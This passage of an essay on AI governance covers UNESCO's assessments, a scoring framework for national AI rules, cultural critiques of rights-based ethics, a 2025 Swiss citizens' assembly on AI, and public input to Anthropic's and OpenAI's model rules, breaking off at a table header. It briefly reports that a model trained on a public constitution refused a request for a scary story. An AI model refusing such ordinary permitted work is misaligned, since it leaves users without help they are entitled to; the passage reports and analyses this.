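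The second tool, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), does allow for rejecting an AI system. It covers a single system and is written mainly for officials who buy AI for public bodies. The project team first describes the system, the people it will affect and the reasons for preferring it to a method without AI. It then works through the principles one at a time, from safety and fairness to public awareness, recording the procedures in place and the good and bad effects it expects. Acceptable evidence therefore includes test results, monitoring plans and the views of affected groups. A team assessing the Dutch model would have had to explain why the model needed nationality as an indicator. The member states also wanted external review and, where appropriate, publication of the results, but the buyer does most of the assessing and no outside body has to approve the purchase.

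More countries have begun a readiness assessment than have finished one. UNESCO was already working with more than fifty countries when Chile's report came out in 2023. By late 2026, at least eight had published or presented a report: Chile, Mexico, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Cambodia, India, Laos and El Salvador. The total is probably much higher. Kazakhstan started only in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

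The reports vary in how much they reveal. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) reports that the country has no finished AI strategy. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, the assessment there found strong legal structures, including laws on data protection and cybersecurity. But in March 2022 the Salvadoran government declared a state of emergency, since renewed repeatedly, that suspended arrested people's rights to a lawyer and to know why the police are holding them. Both the laws and the state of emergency affect how safe Salvadorans are from a faulty police algorithm.

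### From a question to a law in Chile

Chile was the first country to complete the process. The consultancy Foresight ran the assessment with the science ministry. More than 200 people took part in meetings in six regions, and more than 100 experts joined online.

One of the legal questions was whether Chile had a data protection law. Follow-up questions included whether people could have their data deleted, whether the law provided for enforcement and compensation, and whether a data protection authority existed. Chile's law dated from 1999, and no dedicated authority enforced it. UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) described a "pressing need" to update it, and the first recommendation on regulation was to treat the reform as urgent. In 2024, Congress passed a new law that creates a data protection agency. The law's main provisions are due to take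 effect on 1 December 2026.

The bill had been before Congress since 2017, so the assessment at most added pressure to a reform that Chileans had started themselves. The assessment's influence on AI policy is easier to trace. The report recommended updating the national AI policy of 2021, and on 2 May 2024 the government launched a new version together with an AI bill. UNESCO (2024) presented both as following its recommendations. But the government was already revising the policy when the assessors arrived, so they may have influenced the content of the revision more than the decision to make it.

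The assessors also found that Chile had no rules yet on how public bodies should buy AI or on redress for people it harms. The next year, *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) Reconfirms Chile, Brazil and Uruguay* (2024), from ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, again ranked Chile among Latin America's leaders. Both findings can be right, but a reader of the ranking alone would not have learned that Chile lacked rules on redress.

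### What a score hides

UNESCO says it does not aim to rank countries, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score what their laws, strategies and guidance provide on paper. The framework has 25 criteria in five categories. Evaluators break each criterion into smaller items and score each from 1 to 5, where 1 means they found no provision, 2 a vague statement with nobody responsible, 4 a clear provision and 5 a fully specified one. They must cite the text behind every score. By default, each category counts for a fifth of the total.

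In an invented example, two countries both score 3.0.

| Category | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance and safety | 4 | 2 |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | 3 | 3 |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | 3 | 3 |
| User rights, protection and agency | 4 | 2 |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | 1 | 5 |
| **Total (average)** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

A parent whom a benefits model wrongly flags would much rather live in A, where she has clear rights, than in B, where the government has acknowledged the problem but done nothing more about it. The founder of a new AI company may well prefer B, which offers her grants and training programmes. Any weighting of the scores is the evaluator's choice, including an equal one. If she counts rights twice, A wins by 3.2 to 2.8, but if she counts innovation twice, B wins by 3.3 to 2.7.

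A country can also raise its average through easy improvements. Country A can reach 3.2 by publishing vague statements about innovation, because that lifts the last category from 1 to 2. Turning clear rights into fully specified ones would raise the average by the same amount but take far more work. Prabhakar and colleagues know that the steps on their scale are unequal, and they want readers to start with the category results. They also acknowledge that a high score does not show whether a country enforces its policies. They have not yet applied the framework to any country's complete set of policies.

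Scores have one advantage over UNESCO's reports. A UNESCO team works with the government it assesses and needs its goodwill, so its prose can be diplomatic. The summary of Chile's report found "room for improvement" in data protection. A score of 2, listed beside the relevant article of the 1999 law, would have been harder for a minister to ignore. The better format is probably a separate score for each category, with the evidence attached and no total.

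### Whose values?

Both methods assume that people everywhere want roughly the same things from AI, which many critics doubt. They argue that the standard list, which includes individual rights, privacy and autonomy, comes from Europe and North America and treats a society as a collection of separate individuals. The signatures of 193 governments do not refute this criticism, since governments often sign texts whose vocabulary others chose.

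In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi argues from Ubuntu, a southern African ethic which holds that a person is a person through other persons. He argues that Western thinkers defined a person by the ability to reason, and that colonisers used this definition to deny that the people they ruled were fully persons. AI researchers inherited this view of the person when they modelled intelligence on a solitary reasoner. Mhlambi objects to automated systems that exclude marginalised people from their design, turn personal lives into a commodity and concentrate power in a few hands, because they damage the relationships that make people who they are.

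Suppose a lender's app rates a borrower partly by how reliably the people in her phone's contact list repay their debts. A privacy officer would object that the contacts never agreed to this. But even if they had all agreed, borrowers would still have a reason to drop their poorest friends. Ubuntu directly explains why that is bad, while someone who thinks only in terms of individual rights will struggle to say whose right the lender has violated.

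Pak-Hang Wong set out a Confucian alternative in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (2012). He starts from people's roles, such as parent and child, and considers how a technology affects the way people fulfil them. The goal is harmony, which leaves room for disagreement, though it is easy to mistake for obedience. In the *Zuo Commentary*, an ancient Chinese chronicle, the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup, which needs different ingredients because nobody would want to eat water seasoned with water. In the same way, a good minister tells his ruler what is wrong with a plan.

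Both sides could appeal to dignity in the case of the care robot, but a Confucian would judge the robot largely by how it changes the way a son treats his mother. A robot that lifts an old woman out of bed may leave her son with more energy to sit and talk to her, or it may give him an excuse to stop visiting.

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac are concerned more with who profits and who decides than with what a person is. In *Decolonial AI* (2020) they argue that patterns of colonial power survive in the AI industry. Algorithms disadvantage groups that were already subordinate. Companies pay people in poorer countries little to label data, and test products where the law offers little protection. They cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. They also argue that a few rich countries write most of the rules.

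The member states had anticipated some of this. They wrote that every human belongs to "a greater whole", which thrives when all its parts can thrive, and that companies from countries with ethical standards should follow those standards when they export AI to countries that have none. The second rule fits the Cambridge Analytica case well. The readiness questionnaire addresses the decolonial argument less well, because it covers whether data exists to train AI in indigenous languages but not who would own the resulting models or earn money from them.

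### Replies from human rights

Defenders of human rights often respond by pointing out that Europeans did not write the Universal Declaration of 1948 alone. Peng Chun Chang of China was one of its main drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings". But most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote on it.

African states' own charter, adopted in 1981, is better evidence. It puts the rights of peoples and duties to family and community beside individual rights. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, finds a similar mix in South Africa's approach to AI, which combines user rights with economic development and regional solidarity. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz goes further in *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory and Human Rights in South Africa* (2011), arguing that people have dignity because of their capacity for community with others, and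 that serious violations of human rights are wrong because they degrade that capacity. If he is right, someone can accept most of UNESCO's list without accepting the individualism behind it.

Rights also protect people from those who speak in their community's name. Wa Nkongolo describes China's approach to AI as "controlled care", in which the state shields consumers from harmful algorithms while keeping ideological control. Officials may call the result harmony, but Yan Ying would have disagreed, because a ruler who silences his critics creates uniformity instead.

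None of this answers Mohamed, Png and Isaac, who can accept every article of the Universal Declaration and still object to who writes the rules and who does the badly paid work. Their objection calls for a change in who holds power, which a longer list of rights would not bring about.

### Can a pluralist condemn anything?

The Recommendation adopts ethical pluralism, which allows different visions of a good society that share a minimum set of values. This seems a natural compromise. Individuals and groups may define "quality of life" for themselves as long as they don't violate anyone's rights or dignity, and governments should take local customs and religious traditions into account but give human rights precedence. The worry is that a pluralist who respects every tradition will have to excuse whatever a government does in a tradition's name.

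A government might use cameras to track an ethnic minority and say that this preserves social harmony. A pluralist whose minimum consists only of values everyone happens to accept could not use it to object, because the government could veto any value by rejecting it. She needs reasons that hold whether or not the government agrees, and in this case she has several. A human rights lawyer will call the tracking discrimination, Mhlambi can object that it pushes people out of the community, and a Confucian can reply that the government is enforcing sameness rather than harmony. In 1999 the philosopher Charles Taylor described this kind of agreement, in which people accept the same norm for different reasons, as an unforced consensus. The pluralist can therefore condemn the tracking, partly by appealing to the harmony the government claims to value.

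Cases that divide the traditions are harder. Suppose hospital software sends a cancer diagnosis to the patient's family first and lets them decide what to tell her. Ruiping Fan, a Confucian bioethicist, has argued that families should make medical decisions together. Someone who puts autonomy first will find the software outrageous. A pluralist can accept it as a local default if the patient can ask to hear the news herself. If she can't, the pluralist should object, but that objection relies on an individual's right to dissent, which some Confucians would not put first.

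She should admit that pluralism is not neutral between the individual and the group at that point. The best defence is that members of a community disagree about what their relationships require, and a patient who has no way to object has been left out of the harmony her family claims to protect.

### The US decision to leave

The US government has also complained that UNESCO imposes values on others. On 22 July 2025 the State Department announced that the US would leave UNESCO. It accused the organisation of advancing "divisive social and cultural causes" and of focusing too heavily on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it regarded as a globalist agenda at odds with an America First foreign policy. It also objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member state, which it blamed for anti-Israel rhetoric in the organisation. AI was not among the stated reasons. The US remains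 a member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

The American complaint has little in common with the decolonial one. Mohamed, Png and Isaac worried about people with too little influence over AI, whereas the US is home to most of the leading AI companies. The US was also not one of the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation in 2021, because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023.

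The departure changes little legally, because the Recommendation is voluntary for all countries. The loss of funding matters more, since the US was contributing about 8 percent of UNESCO's budget when it announced it would leave. But the country assessments have other sources of funding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private American charity, supported Chile's assessment and, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), India's.

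## The citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025

In November 2025, a citizens' assembly spent four days in Lausanne working out what its members wanted from AI. A citizens' assembly is a group drawn by lot to resemble the population, which learns about a subject, deliberates and makes recommendations. The Lausanne group consisted only of citizens, whereas UNESCO's country assessments reserve no places for citizens as such. The AI Center at EPFL, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in selection by lot, designed and ran the sessions. In Belgium, 60 people drawn by lot had already deliberated on AI from February to April 2024, and Missions Publiques (2024) published their conclusions.

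### From 7,000 letters to 734 answers

The Federal Statistical Office supplied the addresses of 7,000 randomly selected people aged 16 or over in French-speaking Switzerland. Each received a letter inviting them to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and, if they wished, to volunteer for the assembly. The final report, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the results for the 734 people who answered, about one in ten.

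Of these, 87 percent had used at least one AI tool, and 70 percent wanted public authorities to strictly regulate AI development. Nine in ten thought that an AI system should always identify itself as a machine. Eighty-one percent worried about hacking and other malicious uses, and 50 percent worried about unfair decisions by AI systems. Fifty-seven percent trusted universities, 42 percent trusted Swiss authorities and 10 percent trusted technology companies.

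The organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they knew too little about AI, so the true share of users is probably below 87 percent. People who trust universities may also have been more willing to answer a letter from one. The organisers overstated one result when they saw a "clear demand for national governance". They based this on the 31 percent who gave the Swiss government the main responsibility for AI, more than chose any other body, but 27 percent said they didn't know.

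### Why draw lots?

When an organiser invites stakeholders, the organiser decides which interests are represented, and each organisation decides whom to send. Selecting participants by lottery removes both decisions. A trade association cannot send its best negotiator. The people selected have no employer's position to defend, so they can change their minds more easily, but nobody has authorised them to speak on others' behalf.

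A simple lottery among volunteers does not produce a cross-section of the population, because some kinds of people volunteer more than others. Organisers correct for this by stratified selection, dividing the volunteers into groups and fixing the number of seats for each. If 40 percent of a region's residents have a degree, but 120 of the 200 volunteers for a 40-seat assembly do, organisers would reserve 16 seats for graduates instead of the roughly 24 they would get in a simple lottery.

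| | Share of residents | Volunteers | Seats in a simple draw (average) | Seats in a stratified draw | Each volunteer's chance in the stratified draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 40% | 120 | 24 | 16 | 13% |
| No degree | 60% | 80 | 16 | 24 | 30% |

The stratified draw gives volunteers without a degree more than twice the chance of a seat that graduates have, so the assembly matches the region on education. It will not match on traits the organisers leave out of the draw. If 30 percent of residents use AI every day but 60 percent of volunteers do, both with and without a degree, about 24 of the 40 members will be daily users, whereas an assembly that matched the region would have 12.

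Holding a separate draw for each combination of criteria becomes impractical when there are many criteria. Four age groups, two sexes, three levels of education and three political positions make 72 combinations, far too many for 40 seats. Demoscan therefore used a weighted draw, setting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would match all the targets as closely as possible. It used the same method to replace people who dropped out.

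### How well the 40 matched

Of those who answered the questionnaire, 177 people (about a quarter) were willing and able to attend all four days. The EPFL AI Center published figures for each stage of the selection.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Assembly (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0–3 on a scale of 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
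| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The draw worked well for education and sex, with 21 men and 19 women, and partly corrected the shortage of right-wing volunteers. It worked badly for canton. Jura, which has less than 5% of the region's residents, got eight seats, while Vaud, which has more than a third, got nine. The organisers attributed this to chance and a few refusals. But they did not list canton among the criteria for the weights, and Vaud was already badly under-represented among the people who answered the survey.

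The members also voted regularly, and very few were unemployed. Only about 2.5 percent of the people who received a letter ended up in the pool of volunteers, and weighting cannot make up for the absence of the rest. The organisers knew from the questionnaire what each volunteer thought of AI, so they could have balanced the group on that as well as on age and politics.

Most members were Swiss nationals. The others had a say in the assembly even though, like the foreign parents in the Dutch benefits scandal, they cannot vote in national elections.

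### Four days, from issues to proposals

Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, opened the briefing on 1 November by covering the history of AI, how it works, open models, Swiss projects, and the data, computing power and energy that AI needs. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. On the second day Salathé spoke again, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an association he had co-founded to bring more technical expertise into politics.

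The members then worked in small groups and met in plenary sessions to compare results. By the end of the first weekend, they had held a preference vote and arrived at eight clusters of issues. Two weeks later, they reduced these to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. Five groups each took one issue and wrote objectives for it. On the last day, the members turned the objectives into proposals, some addressed to society and some to politicians, and settled disagreements by vote. They edited the wording together on a large screen.

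The plan was to keep two proposals for each audience on each issue, 20 in total. The organisers give that total everywhere, but the French and English versions of the final report both contain only 19, because the fifth issue has just one proposal for society. The organisers published no vote counts, so readers cannot tell a unanimous proposal from one that barely passed.

Survey respondents could pick up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and only about 17 percent picked preventing unemployment and supporting workers. The assembly, however, made work one of its five issues. Deliberation may have changed people's priorities, but the difference may instead come from the survey's limit of two choices, since 59 percent of respondents had said they worried about job losses.

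### Three proposals and the societies behind them

On work, the members asked politicians to "Tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI". The idea is that a society should not let a few people bear the harm from progress that benefits others. The related objective is to guarantee the dignity of people who lose their jobs. The tax or levy is the boldest of the proposals and one of the hardest to carry out. The members did not specify a rate, or whether the "provider" is the company that sells the software or the employer who replaces staff with it. An official would also have to show that AI, and not a shortage of orders, had caused someone to lose her job.

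Another proposal is to "Increase funding for social, cultural, sporting and artistic activities", with scouts, theatre and local sports clubs among the examples. On this view, a good society is one in which people spend time together. In their preamble, the assembly's members urged everyone to keep human friends and to avoid treating AI as human. This comes close to perfectionism, the view that the state may promote a good human life. A supporter of liberal neutrality could still vote for the funding on the grounds that it prevents dependence on chatbots, which the members also wanted to limit, but not on the grounds that these activities are a better way to spend time.

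The members also wanted to "Create a label that guarantees the origin of outputs", backed by proof of human creation and a tamper-proof digital signature. They had in mind a society in which people know what they are dealing with and value human work as such. The label would mark human work, whereas the AI Act requires providers to mark AI output. The signature is the weak point, because it can prove who signed a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the signer or a chatbot wrote it. If the label became common, people might also suspect honest amateurs who had not applied for it.

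The members' best-known message was "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not want AI to make decisions in their place, and they wanted everyone to remain free not to use it. Both demands appear in the preamble, but no proposal specifically puts either into practice. For example, none would require a bank or a tax office to offer a human alternative. The closest proposal calls for legislation and an independent audit body to check ethical compliance, but it does not specify what the law should contain.

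### Has anyone answered?

No federal or cantonal authority appears to have published a reply by December 2026, and none was obliged to, because none had commissioned the assembly. On its project page, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the EPFL AI Center offers the results as a "compass" for policymakers. In the center's announcement, *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé hoped to extend the exercise to the country's other language regions.

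The federal government is preparing AI rules separately. It has to put the Council of Europe's convention on AI into Swiss law, and the Federal Office of Justice is due to finish a preliminary draft by the end of 2026. Expedition Zukunft's *Synthèse de la journée de travail participative du 27 octobre 2025* records a participatory working day on the subject, held five days before the assembly first met. The formal consultation on the binding rules should open in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). Anyone may respond to a Swiss consultation, so the assembly's members could still submit their proposals.

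### Montreal and Edinburgh

The Montreal Declaration, one of the six documents from which AI4People drew its principles, came out of a more open process. Its organisers presented a draft with seven values at a forum in November 2017. During 2018 more than 500 people discussed it, many of them at workshops in public libraries, where they considered imagined cases set in 2025. The final version of December 2018 has ten principles, including solidarity and prudence, which were not in the draft. Participants volunteered and were not chosen by lot, so the process showed how interested people would improve an existing draft. The Swiss assembly's members started without a draft and chose their own issues.

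In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 stakeholders from government, the National Health Service (NHS), finance, academia, civil society and the wider public for a single day. Some of their recommendations are more exact than the Swiss ones. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that they called for a law letting private companies use Scottish NHS data only if this benefits the public. People who work with health data know where the gaps in the law are. The participants also called for trusts that would share the gains from new data centres with nearby communities, and recommended that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI.

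### A global assembly

Many decisions about AI affect people far outside the country where someone takes them. After interviews and workshops in mid-2024, Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out five ways to involve the world's public:

- citizens review the results of AI summits and international scientific reports
- an independent global assembly on AI meets in its own right
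- organisers hold many local dialogues around the world and combine the results
- large numbers of people take part through technology that gathers and sorts their views
- existing deliberative bodies add AI to their agendas

The options trade depth against reach. A single assembly lets a farmer from Bihar argue with a programmer from Lagos, but it would have few seats for most of the world. If organisers filled 100 seats in proportion to population, India and China would have about 35 between them and Switzerland, on average, a tenth of one. Local dialogues reach more people in their own languages, but somebody then has to merge hundreds of reports and gains much of the power meant for the participants. A review of summits has an obvious audience, but it ties the citizens to an agenda that governments have already set.

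### Decoration or unpaid work

Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that organisations can use participation for show. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. An example of participation as work is picking out traffic lights in photographs to prove you are human, which may label data for a company without your being paid or knowing it. In a consultation, an organisation typically collects people's views over a short period and then does as it likes. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected gain some power. The criticism applies most obviously to AI companies, some of which have run public consultations online, but also to universities.

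The Swiss assembly was a consultation. Its members contributed a total of 160 days, and the final report does not mention whether they were paid. EPFL, which helped develop the Swiss language model Apertus, gained evidence for its claim to be a trusted platform for public debate. Members gave the final report an average rating of 10.4 out of 11, which shows that they were happy with the result but not that the assembly had any influence.

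EPFL can fairly reply that it never promised influence. Critics of citizens' assemblies usually cite the French climate assembly, whose proposals President Macron had promised to pass on unfiltered. According to Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (2026), the authorities carried out very few of its 150 proposals. The political scientist Julien Vrydagh told Swissinfo that when politicians set up an assembly and ignore the results, the wider public feels used as well as the participants. Promising only to publish the proposals and see what happens does less damage than breaking a promise. Still, it would take little effort to find an authority willing to reply to each proposal by a fixed date, and an organiser who cannot find one should say so in the letter of invitation.

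### More participation, more democracy?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, even when their participation has influence. He argues that many of these decisions do not need the democratic legitimacy that laws need, and that legislatures and regulators already exist for those that do. He adds that broad participation takes time and money, which creates injustices of its own, and that participants can overlook moral problems that do not concern them. The Swiss proposals give some support to this last point, since none deals with the badly paid workers abroad who label data for AI systems.

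In 2026, a majority of Geneva's cantonal parliament used a similar argument against a planned assembly on democracy, unrelated to AI. The majority complained that the project lacked a specific mandate and existed in a "vague institutional space". The canton cancelled the assembly in late February, shortly before it was due to start, although a thousand people had registered.

Selection by lot answers the complaint that participation takes too much of people's time better than most forms of participation do. Forty people gave up two weekends on behalf of two million others. But this still excludes people who work on Saturdays or have nobody to look after their children, unless organisers pay someone to cover for them. The EPFL assembly could only advise, so it did not bypass elected representatives. Vrydagh would like assemblies to have a veto over bills, which would force parliaments to work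 with them. Himmelreich's objection would then apply in full, because 40 people whom voters had not elected and could not remove would be able to block elected representatives.

An assembly can have some influence without a veto. Before a national vote on affordable housing in 2020, Demoscan had a citizens' panel in Sion write a short statement to inform local voters. In June 2026, campaigners in Geneva launched an initiative to put assemblies into the cantonal constitution. According to La Télé's *Genève : initiative pour des assemblées citoyennes thématiques* (2026), each would have 50 members drawn by lot and would report to the cantonal parliament, which would keep its powers. Voter approval of the initiative would answer the objection that such assemblies lack a mandate.

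In *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism*, the political scientist Welp argues that an assembly disbands after writing its recommendations, while parties and movements keep pressing for what they want, and that better rules would not remove this limitation. The Swiss members left no organisation to campaign for the tax or the label. This is a reason not to expect assemblies to replace parties, but a party looking for a policy on AI could still adopt the proposals.

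### Who picks the experts?

The people who frame an assembly's question and choose its speakers can steer its members even when they vote freely. EPFL hosted the assembly, co-funded it with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, and supplied the main expert. The members then asked politicians for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL and Apertus among the examples. They also reported viewing AI more favourably at the end than at the beginning. Edinburgh's participants likewise called for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts.

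None of this proves manipulation. Universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey before Salathé spoke, and people often become less afraid of a technology when they understand it. The members also asked for things an AI enthusiast would be unlikely to suggest, such as the tax. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 in the exit survey, but this is weak evidence, because people who can tell when a speaker is pushing them still cannot notice an argument that nobody made. The named speakers included no trade unionist, artist or critic of public spending on AI, any of whom might have changed the debate on the proposals about work, copyright or research funds.

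In EPFL's partial defence, it did leave the agenda wide open, but this made the proposals vague. With all of AI to cover in four days, the members produced proposals such as "Develop and adopt protective measures" for workers, which any government could accept without doing anything. A narrower question, such as whether benefits offices may use risk scores, would have given the members time to settle details, but it would also have given more power to whoever wrote it.

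Other organisers have tried to divide that power. For a separate national assembly in 2025, the University of Zurich let the 22,000 people it invited choose among five topics, although someone still had to draw up the list. In Brussels, a panel of outside experts oversees both the content and the process of an assembly of about 65 residents on digital policy in autumn 2026 (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). One member of the panel is FARI, itself an AI institute run by two universities. An assembly would be harder to steer if people who disagree about AI each chose some of the speakers, and if the members could call others after the first weekend.

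## Public input to the rules of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public how their models should behave, whereas the Swiss assembly's members wrote proposals for politicians who had not asked for them. The companies can also act on the answers by retraining a model, which doesn't require a new law. Anthropic calls its written rules for the Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec.

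### Why a company's rules matter to a society

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user to justify selling tobacco. A business adviser makes the same choice for her own clients, but OpenAI makes it for everyone who has not given the model other instructions. More than a billion people now use AI, so rules like this one affect how a large part of humanity gets advice, hears about religion or learns of a risk. Custom and law used to settle most of these matters.

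The Model Spec contains hard rules and defaults. Users and the developers who build on OpenAI's models cannot override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. They can override a default, but many people never will. OpenAI also controls the whole process, from writing the principles and training the model on them to testing the results and correcting failures.

The wording of such documents can affect a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents about a set of rules before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which rules the artificial documents had discussed. But writing a rule down does not guarantee that a model will follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

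### A constitution by 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write a constitution and trained a model on it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance it by race. They admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced too many useless answers. The filter excluded the people who knew least about chatbots, who may still have to deal with one at a bank or a clinic.

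The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. The participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, but did not discuss the statements with each other.

Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. The researchers ranked these by a measure of agreement and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded each as an instruction for choosing between answers. For example, three statements about disability became one principle favouring the answer most accessible to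 disabled people. The finished constitution has 75 principles.

Anthropic had published its training method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In this method, a model writes two answers to a prompt, and a model then judges which better fits a principle from the constitution. Further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the Public constitution and another on the Standard constitution, the 58 principles Anthropic had published for Claude. They kept everything else the same so that any difference between the models would come from the principles.

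The Public constitution and Anthropic's own share about half their ideas. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Anthropic had borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included several principles against offending non-Western audiences. The Public constitution has no direct equivalent of these, although the researchers had included respect for non-Western perspectives among the starting statements.

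| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias in nine areas, such as disability (BBQ) | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

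Elo points come from chess and measure how often one side wins. On the usual scale, a lead of 22 points means people would prefer the Standard model's answer in about 53 percent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues called this difference only just statistically significant, and their abstract describes the models as equivalent. The bias test consists of questions that the model cannot answer from the information given, so a biased model relies on stereotypes. The fall in bias was comparatively large for disability, possibly because of the principle on access.

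The Public model also matched Americans' political opinions less well than the Standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues thought this was because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often. This doesn't contradict the public's input, since people may want a chatbot that doesn't give opinions, even ones they share.

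Other principles had effects that the voters may not have wanted. One was that the model should choose the "least scary" answer. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined and the Standard model wrote one. The people who agreed that AI should not be scary were perhaps thinking of machines that threaten humanity, and nobody asked them about scary stories. Huang and colleagues recognised that they should have shown participants examples of a model's behaviour. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and had no direct measure of how well it followed any of them. *C3AI* (2025) reports that researchers had not yet investigated how well models follow specific principles.

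### How Polis measures agreement

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. It then estimates, for each group, the probability that a member agrees with a statement, and multiplies these probabilities together. The estimate is

(agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2).

The added numbers keep a few votes from producing an estimate of 0 or 1. A group in which nobody has voted yet gets an estimate of one half.

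Suppose there are two groups, one of 300 people and one of 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in the group of 300 | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 285 | 30 | 79% | 286/302 × 31/102 = 0.29 |
| Statement Y | 210 | 70 | 70% | 211/302 × 71/102 = 0.49 |

X has more supporters, but Y has the higher score because both groups like it about equally. The formula is based on the value judgement that each group's consent matters equally, whatever the group's size. In this example, one more agreeing vote from the smaller group raises Y's score about three times as much as one more from the larger group. Someone who thinks every person should count equally would choose X, while someone who fears that a majority will impose its rules on a minority has a reason to choose Y.

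Polis sorted participants in Anthropic's experiment into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution had a score of 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right, because the formula protects only minorities whose votes form a distinct group. If 8 percent of each group are blind and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores about 0.85 and passes easily. The formula also gives a minority group something like a veto, which helps it block rules it dislikes but not pass rules it needs. Disabled people did well in this experiment because many others supported them.

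One rejected statement would have put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups, so the Public constitution has no guidance for when the common good conflicts with someone's liberty, although it does include an instruction to encourage the common good. Theories of a good society disagree most about such conflicts.

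### A Taiwanese method without a parliament

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and hoped that public participation could overcome partisan divides. Another project from 2023 gives reason to doubt that it could. OpenAI had awarded ten $100,000 grants to teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One went to the British think tank Chatham House, the research organisation AI Objectives Institute, and vTaiwan, a community of volunteers who use digital tools to involve the public in Taiwanese policy. When vTaiwan took up the regulation of Uber, for example, it brought together Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers.

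*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that ran several rounds of voting on Polis. An international group of 528 people first proposed priorities for governing AI. Organisers then used language models to help summarise the results and pick out a divisive question for further rounds, including one with young people from many countries and one in Taiwan. The question was whether AI should answer differently in different places on topics such as women's rights or LGBTQ rights. The team called the process recursive because they planned to feed the results of each round into later ones.

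| Round | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
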